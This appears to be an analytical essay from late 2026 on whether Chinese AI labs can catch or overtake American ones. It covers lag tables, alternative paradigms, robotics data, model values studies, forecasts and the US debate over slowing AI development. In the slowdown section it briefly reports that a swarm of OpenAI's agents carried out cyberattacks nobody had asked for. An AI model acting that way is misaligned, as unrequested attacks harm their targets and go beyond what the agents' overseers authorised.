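This kind of acceleration favours whoever is ahead. The laboratory with the best model can start using it to build the next one months before anyone else gets access, and a laboratory with more chips can run more copies. Chinese developers can access released American models through resellers, but not unreleased ones.

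The table below shows what would happen if American progress doubled in speed once, when Chinese models were six and a half months behind. It measures ability in months of progress at the old speed.

| Months after the speed-up | Gap in ability if Chinese labs keep the lag at 6.5 months | Gap in ability if Chinese labs stay at the old speed | Lag if Chinese labs stay at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
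| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 months |
| 12 | 13 | 18.5 | 9.3 months |
| 24 | 13 | 30.5 | 15.3 months |

If Chinese laboratories stay the same number of months behind, the gap in ability doubles and then stops growing, unless American progress keeps accelerating. If they continue at their old speed, the lag in months still doesn't change for the first six and a half months, because they are passing levels that American models reached before the speed-up. A steady lag in late 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a widening gap in ability.

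How much the lag should have grown depends on when the acceleration began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dates it to roughly the summer of 2026, in which case the lag would hardly have started to grow by December. But if progress doubled in speed after October 2025, where METR's comparison period ends, and Chinese laboratories had stayed at the old speed, they would now be about ten months behind. Their released models are not that far behind, so either they have sped up too, or much of the extra American progress is in unreleased models. thezvi favours the second explanation, since the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

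AI may also help real research less than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. AI completes much shorter tasks at these companies than forecasts based on METR's charts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. If this continues, research will speed up less and a steady lag becomes more likely. Chinese laboratories can also automate their own work, and Kimi K3 already writes fast code for AI chips about as well as the best American models.

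### A lead from outside language models

Chinese developers would have a better chance of leading if language models reached a limit and another approach replaced them, because some of the American laboratories' experience would lose its value. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that China has prepared for this better than the United States, where companies have put most of their money into language models.

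Most of the alternatives they describe are modelled on the brain or the body. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is developing networks whose units send timed pulses, as nerve cells do. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, also of the Academy, think that learning rules found in biology could improve or replace backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired systems and with "embodied" ones, such as robots, that learn by acting in the world. Even Z.ai's Tang Jie, who has built several language models, believes that human-level AI has to be embodied. Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the harshest critic, compares China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach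 the moon.

Official plans support some of this research. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-like and embodied systems. The city's Haidian district, home to 1,300 AI companies, followed in April 2024 with a three-year plan for embodied AI. But four of the five items in the relevant part of the city's 2023 plan were about large models, so the new paths were an addition to the main effort.

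The evidence from research papers is weak. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers with mainly Chinese authors on general AI and language models, kept 63 relevant ones, and picked out 24 that address language models' problems. Several of the 24 propose better ways to prompt or adapt language models rather than alternatives to them. A search limited to Chinese papers also can't show that Chinese research is more varied than American research.

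Events since the study came out have favoured language models. Zhu listed their lack of mathematical reasoning as one reason they could not lead to general intelligence, but in 2026 American models proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

If a Chinese laboratory found a new paradigm, its lead might be short. The time followers take to catch up has halved with each recent era of language models, and American laboratories would be unusually strong followers because they have several times as many chips. Most Chinese laboratories also publish their methods. The discovery would show that Chinese laboratories can originate a paradigm, but a lasting lead would require something American companies could not quickly copy or buy, perhaps data from Chinese factories and robots.

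### Cheap models, factories and robots

China's government may not share OpenAI's goal of reaching AGI. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers instead want AI to make many industries more productive. He sees Chinese developers as competing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to Beijing's priorities and to constraints on the industry, so companies with more chips might have chosen differently.

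Specialists disagree about the government's aim partly because they interpret 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), a term used in official documents, differently. Hannas and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds most human mental skills, and call it a key strategic goal. Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, takes it to mean AI that is useful in many fields but not necessarily as intelligent as a person. If Hannas and colleagues are right, China is in the same race as the American laboratories, but if Luong is right, it may be content to follow them.

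Luong describes two loops that could make this strategy succeed. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users around the world, who adapt and improve them, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, companies put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, and developers use the resulting data, which isn't available on the web, to make better models. American export controls affect the digital loop because training frontier models takes advanced chips, but they have little effect on the physical loop, which needs fewer of those chips.

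The evidence for the digital loop is stronger. By March 2026 developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Price is part of the reason. In January Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index. Chan adds that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

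But popularity doesn't automatically improve the original model. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't have to send Alibaba any data, so Alibaba learns only from what users choose to publish. The owner of a closed model sees far more of how people use it. Alibaba also kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. If other companies do the same with their best models, the digital loop will weaken.

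China's manufacturing gives it an obvious advantage in robotics. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoids on their assembly lines, and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. Robot makers can also share suppliers with China's producers of electric cars, phones and batteries. The government has made embodied AI a priority of its new $138 billion venture capital fund. According to Luong, the government also lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it.

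None of this shows that the data already makes Chinese robots more capable. Chan considers Google DeepMind's and Physical Intelligence's robotics models among the best in the world, and notes that Waymo and Tesla are regarded as the global leaders in self-driving. He thinks American companies will struggle instead to manufacture on a Chinese scale. Factory owners may also keep their data to themselves, as the owners of Chinese apps do. The case for the physical loop would be stronger if Chinese robots improved faster than American ones as more Chinese robots went to work. If factories bought thousands of robots that still depended on foreign models for their abilities, China would have a large robot industry without a lead in AI.

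### Do national conditions show in the models themselves?

Chinese rules from 2023 require developers to build socialist values into their models. The state also funds research on giving AI values that serve "the people and the state", as Hannas and colleagues put it. Chinese models may therefore have recognisably Chinese values.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered 36 questions on moral attitudes, such as whether children should learn loyalty to their country, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered every question 20 times in English and in Chinese, and was told to be Chinese, told to be American, or given no nationality. The researchers then compared the pattern of answers with those of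 about 1,000 people for the moral questions and 5,000 for the World Values Survey questions, roughly half from each country.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. This skew was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. On a moral questionnaire, the models' country of origin made no detectable difference to the skew. Asking in Chinese or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person reduced the skew only slightly.

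The moral questionnaire is a doubtful guide to national values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The World Values Survey doesn't have this problem, but Haslett and colleagues had to leave out some of its political questions because there were no Chinese answers to them. The study therefore provides little evidence about politics, where the state's rules probably have the most effect. For everyday ethics, the shared pre-training data is the most likely explanation, and distillation from American models may add to the effect.

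Differences between Chinese laboratories can also be larger than those between countries. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four Chinese models each describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-5.4 Mini, an American model, turned all the written descriptions into code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

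The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 players, four of each type, in which successful types spread until one took over. If all types were equally good, the aggressive one would win a third of the time. It won 1 per cent of 500 runs with Qwen3-Max's strategies, 2 per cent with Kimi K2.5's and 9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The average for the four Chinese laboratories was 5.0 per cent, the same as for Western models in earlier work, although that work converted the strategies to code differently.

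Qwen's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones because they never cooperated and other players retaliated. DeepSeek's aggressive strategies cooperated some of the time and did better. The experiment measures how well a model's aggressive strategies compete, not how aggressive the model is, so these figures don't mean that Qwen is gentle and DeepSeek is ruthless. They are still a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its country alone.

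### How the forecasts have done so far

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Tencent's Yao Shunyu, speaking at the same summit, thought China could catch up in that period, though he saw its lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Both forecasts could be right, because catching up is easier than overtaking.

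The periods covered by both forecasts end between January 2029 and January 2031, so neither has failed yet. To close a seven-month lag by then, Chinese developers would have to gain between 1.4 and 2.3 months a year. In 2026 they gained about half a month, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error. Yao's forecast can now come true only if they catch up faster than that, while Lin's will hold if nothing changes.

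Tang Jie made a bolder prediction in June, though he had warned in January that the gap might be widening. When Elon Musk said on X that he expected a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5 "probably" in the first quarter of 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long" (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Tang had just released GLM-5.2, which ranked second only to Fable 5 at writing the visible parts of websites, and as the founder of a listed company he had a reason to sound confident.

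About a month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's K3, overtook Fable 5 in a ranking of web page code, but it trailed Fable 5 overall. Tang's prediction could still come true for overall performance by its deadline at the end of December. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Chinese models usually lag by six and a half months, so one would be expected to match it around Christmas. However, Z.ai's own best candidate, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule and may not appear until 2027, which makes Musk's date look slightly more likely. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would still be behind Anthropic, which has since released the stronger Fable 5.2.

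### China and the American debate on slowing down

Beliefs about China's prospects affect how fast Americans think their own companies should develop AI. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

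Competition from China limits how far he would slow AI development. Qian quotes his argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

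On these figures, the lead is about six and a half months on released models, and perhaps nine allowing for unreleased ones, which is too short for the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Others used China as a reason not to slow down at all. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing was also hostile to the proposal. The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

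Qian replied to Amodei by asking how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how much of a lead they needed. In practice they seemed to want as large a lead as possible, and a country with that goal will never find it safe to slow down. One way to enlarge the lead is to let AI speed up American research, but Amodei wants to restrain that.

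Qian thinks fear of China rests largely on supposed advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's, and cheap power can't replace missing chips. This is a strong reply to people who believe China has a hidden advantage but a weaker one to Amodei, because a lead of six or nine months is shorter than a year or two even if China has no such advantage.

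ChinaTalk questions the argument's assumption that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six more months to learn from it. Limiting American companies' computing power might also reduce their lead less than one would expect. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives them a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, each doubling adds a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

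This estimate assumes that compute matters in the same way as before, which may be wrong if AI does more of the research and needs chips to do it. Delayed American releases would also make Chinese models seem to catch up, because the public would be comparing them with older American models. That could strengthen the fears Qian describes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. He rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead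 is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
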